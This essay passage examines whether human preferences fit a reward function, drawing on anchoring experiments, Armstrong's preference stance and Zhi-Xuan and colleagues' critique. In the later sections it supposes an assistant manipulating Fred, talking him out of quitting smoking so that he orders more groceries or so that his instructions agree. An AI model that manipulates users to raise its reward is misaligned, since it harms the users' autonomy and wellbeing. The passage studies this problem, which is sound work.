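Real people may also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Utility theory rules this out because it requires preferences to be *transitive*, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued, partly from experiments, that in many economic situations the theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately.

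A person with circular preferences can lose money by acting on them. If Fred has gum, he will pay a cent to swap it for a cigarette, another to swap the cigarette for nothing, and a third to get the gum back. But a person can lack a complete ranking without being exploitable in this way. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls an argument that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit is equivalent to a committee of subagents, each maximising its own utility. For example, if all three of Fred's subagents had to agree to a swap, he would keep whichever option he started with. Nobody could take his money through these swaps, though he would still have no overall ranking of the three options.

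### Prices from a social security number

Even a person whose choices are perfectly consistent may not have had a reward function before anyone asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could decide whether they really bought it, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

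The table shows the average price that students were willing to pay for four of the products.

| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

This is an example of *anchoring*, in which a number people have just considered influences their later answers. The digits have nothing to do with anyone's taste in wine. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and on average both groups would pay about 35 per cent more for the rare wine than for the average one. A later paper by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, concludes that the same person can value something at 10 dollars or 30, depending on accidents such as which random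 price they considered first.

Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay between 5 and 30 dollars for the average wine and between 10 and 50 for the rare one. If their number ends in 25 and they agree to buy the average wine at that price, they have set a precedent, and the rare wine must now be worth more than 25 dollars to them. Their later choices will be consistent with the first, so an observer could fit a reward function to those choices very well. A different number might have led to a different reward function that fitted just as well.

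Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the effect. In another experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They knew what the noise was like, and hearing it repeatedly did not reduce the effect.

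However, other researchers have not always found this effect. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave 316 people a bottle of wine each and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and 9.90 euros. The participants said whether they would sell the bottle at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 1.07 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2003 experiment with social security numbers, the corresponding ratios were between 2.2 and 3.5. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that people may resist an anchor when they know the product well or can see that the number is random.

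*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measurements, finds a large average effect on many kinds of judgement, even after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect is smaller or absent when the numbers are random or people have a reason to answer accurately. Both conditions apply to the experiment with social security numbers, so its threefold differences are probably not typical.

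The students still had some preferences. An assistant could safely buy them the keyboard instead of the trackball at the same price. But it could not learn from their choices whether 40 dollars was too much for the keyboard, because they may not have had an opinion until someone asked.

### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong takes the more radical view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses for some purpose, rather than a fact about the person. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a chess program, whereas physics works better for planets. Armstrong's *preference stance* also allows for irrationality, and its purpose is to find out what someone wants to help them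 get it.

On this view, preferences seem like facts only because people use their own minds as a model for interpreting one another. Armstrong says that an AI system without this habit could predict people perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and not be wrong.

A commenter, Veedrac, objected that some preferences are plainly real. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. Veedrac compared a reward function to a temperature scale. We can choose a scale on which hotter things have lower numbers, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion which of two things is hotter. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would still not find any specific set of preferences in us. Armstrong added that it is enough for us to have them in a subjective sense, which we can partly define through empathy and self-reflection.

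Veedrac's argument is persuasive about agony, where a person's feelings, choices and considered opinions all agree. It is less helpful with Fred, whose craving and regret are both real feelings. Someone who knew everything about both would still have to decide which the assistant should serve. Armstrong's view implies that the assistant needs a human way of interpreting people as well as good predictions. But people who interpret Fred the same way may still disagree about the evening order, so the assistant's designers would also have to choose whose judgement it should follow.

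### Values that don't add up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have preferences, but argue that these come from something more basic. Fred may prefer gum to a cigarette because it is healthier, or a cigarette to gum because it is more enjoyable. A utility function records only how much he prefers one to the other. An observer who doesn't know his reasons may not be able to predict what he would want in a new situation, such as when a safer cigarette comes on the market.

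A utility function also requires that any two options be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, a gift of 100 dollars towards the move would make her prefer moving, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

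They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as health, pleasure and cost. The person then weighs these standards in a way that depends on the situation, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person chooses an action that fits the resulting preferences. The agent with three subagents is a crude version of this model that uses voting to weigh the standards.

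A more realistic version could represent Fred as having the same standards in the morning and evening but weighting them differently. An observer would then have to infer each standard and how its weight changes, which requires more information than inferring one reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal this structure, and suggest using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "healthy".

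### Where one reward function is good enough

Reward functions have a good practical defence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of it. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward function, which gives each option a single number, can then represent their preferences well enough, as in Google's use of IRL to recommend routes. It is also more compact than a list of every comparison a person would make, which would be enormous and still provide little information about options that were not on it.

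The approximation is safest when the system has a limited task. If a shopping program misjudges how much Fred likes expensive cheese, he ends up with the wrong cheese. The same program would have no basis for deciding whether he should smoke, because it learned his preferences in situations that did not involve that choice.

Giving a general assistant a separate reward function for each task doesn't solve the problem if it tries to maximise the total. Suppose it earns 9 points for a successful grocery order and 3 for a day of helping Fred quit. It could then earn more by persuading him to forget about quitting and order more groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant could avoid this incentive if it had preferences about how to do each task but none about which task to do. They add that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

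### What a general assistant should aim for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have a general assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. It would still learn about Fred's preferences, but satisfying them would not be its only aim. It would admit uncertainty, respect his autonomy, avoid manipulating him, and recognise that his values can matter more than his immediate requests. It would help the emigrant understand her options without pretending to know which is best.

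These standards can conflict. At ten in the evening, respect for Fred's autonomy may favour ordering the cigarettes, while respect for his values favours refusing. The assistant could partly avoid this conflict by asking him in the morning what to do if he changes his mind. But if he later says that the morning's answer no longer counts, the assistant must again choose between the two standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate such standards, which makes the choice public but leaves open what they should decide.

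More recent work mostly develops this criticism. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions whether a machine that follows people's preferences will also follow their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the methods try to allow for a variety of values. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment should be a continuing social process, because preferences depend on context and change over time.

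*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people also form preferences while using AI systems. An assistant could talk Fred out of wanting to quit smoking. His morning and evening instructions would then agree, so the assistant could satisfy both. Measured only by satisfied preferences, it would do at least as well as an assistant that helped him quit. The paper also notes that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

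*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) holds that AI should be aligned to what people aspire to on reflection. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so making preferences consistent would not be enough. For example, it would have AI systems be accurate rather than flattering, because people want that on reflection. This approach supports Fred's wish to quit if he still has it after thinking it over. It would be less helpful to the emigrant, who could reflect for years and still not rank freedom against security.
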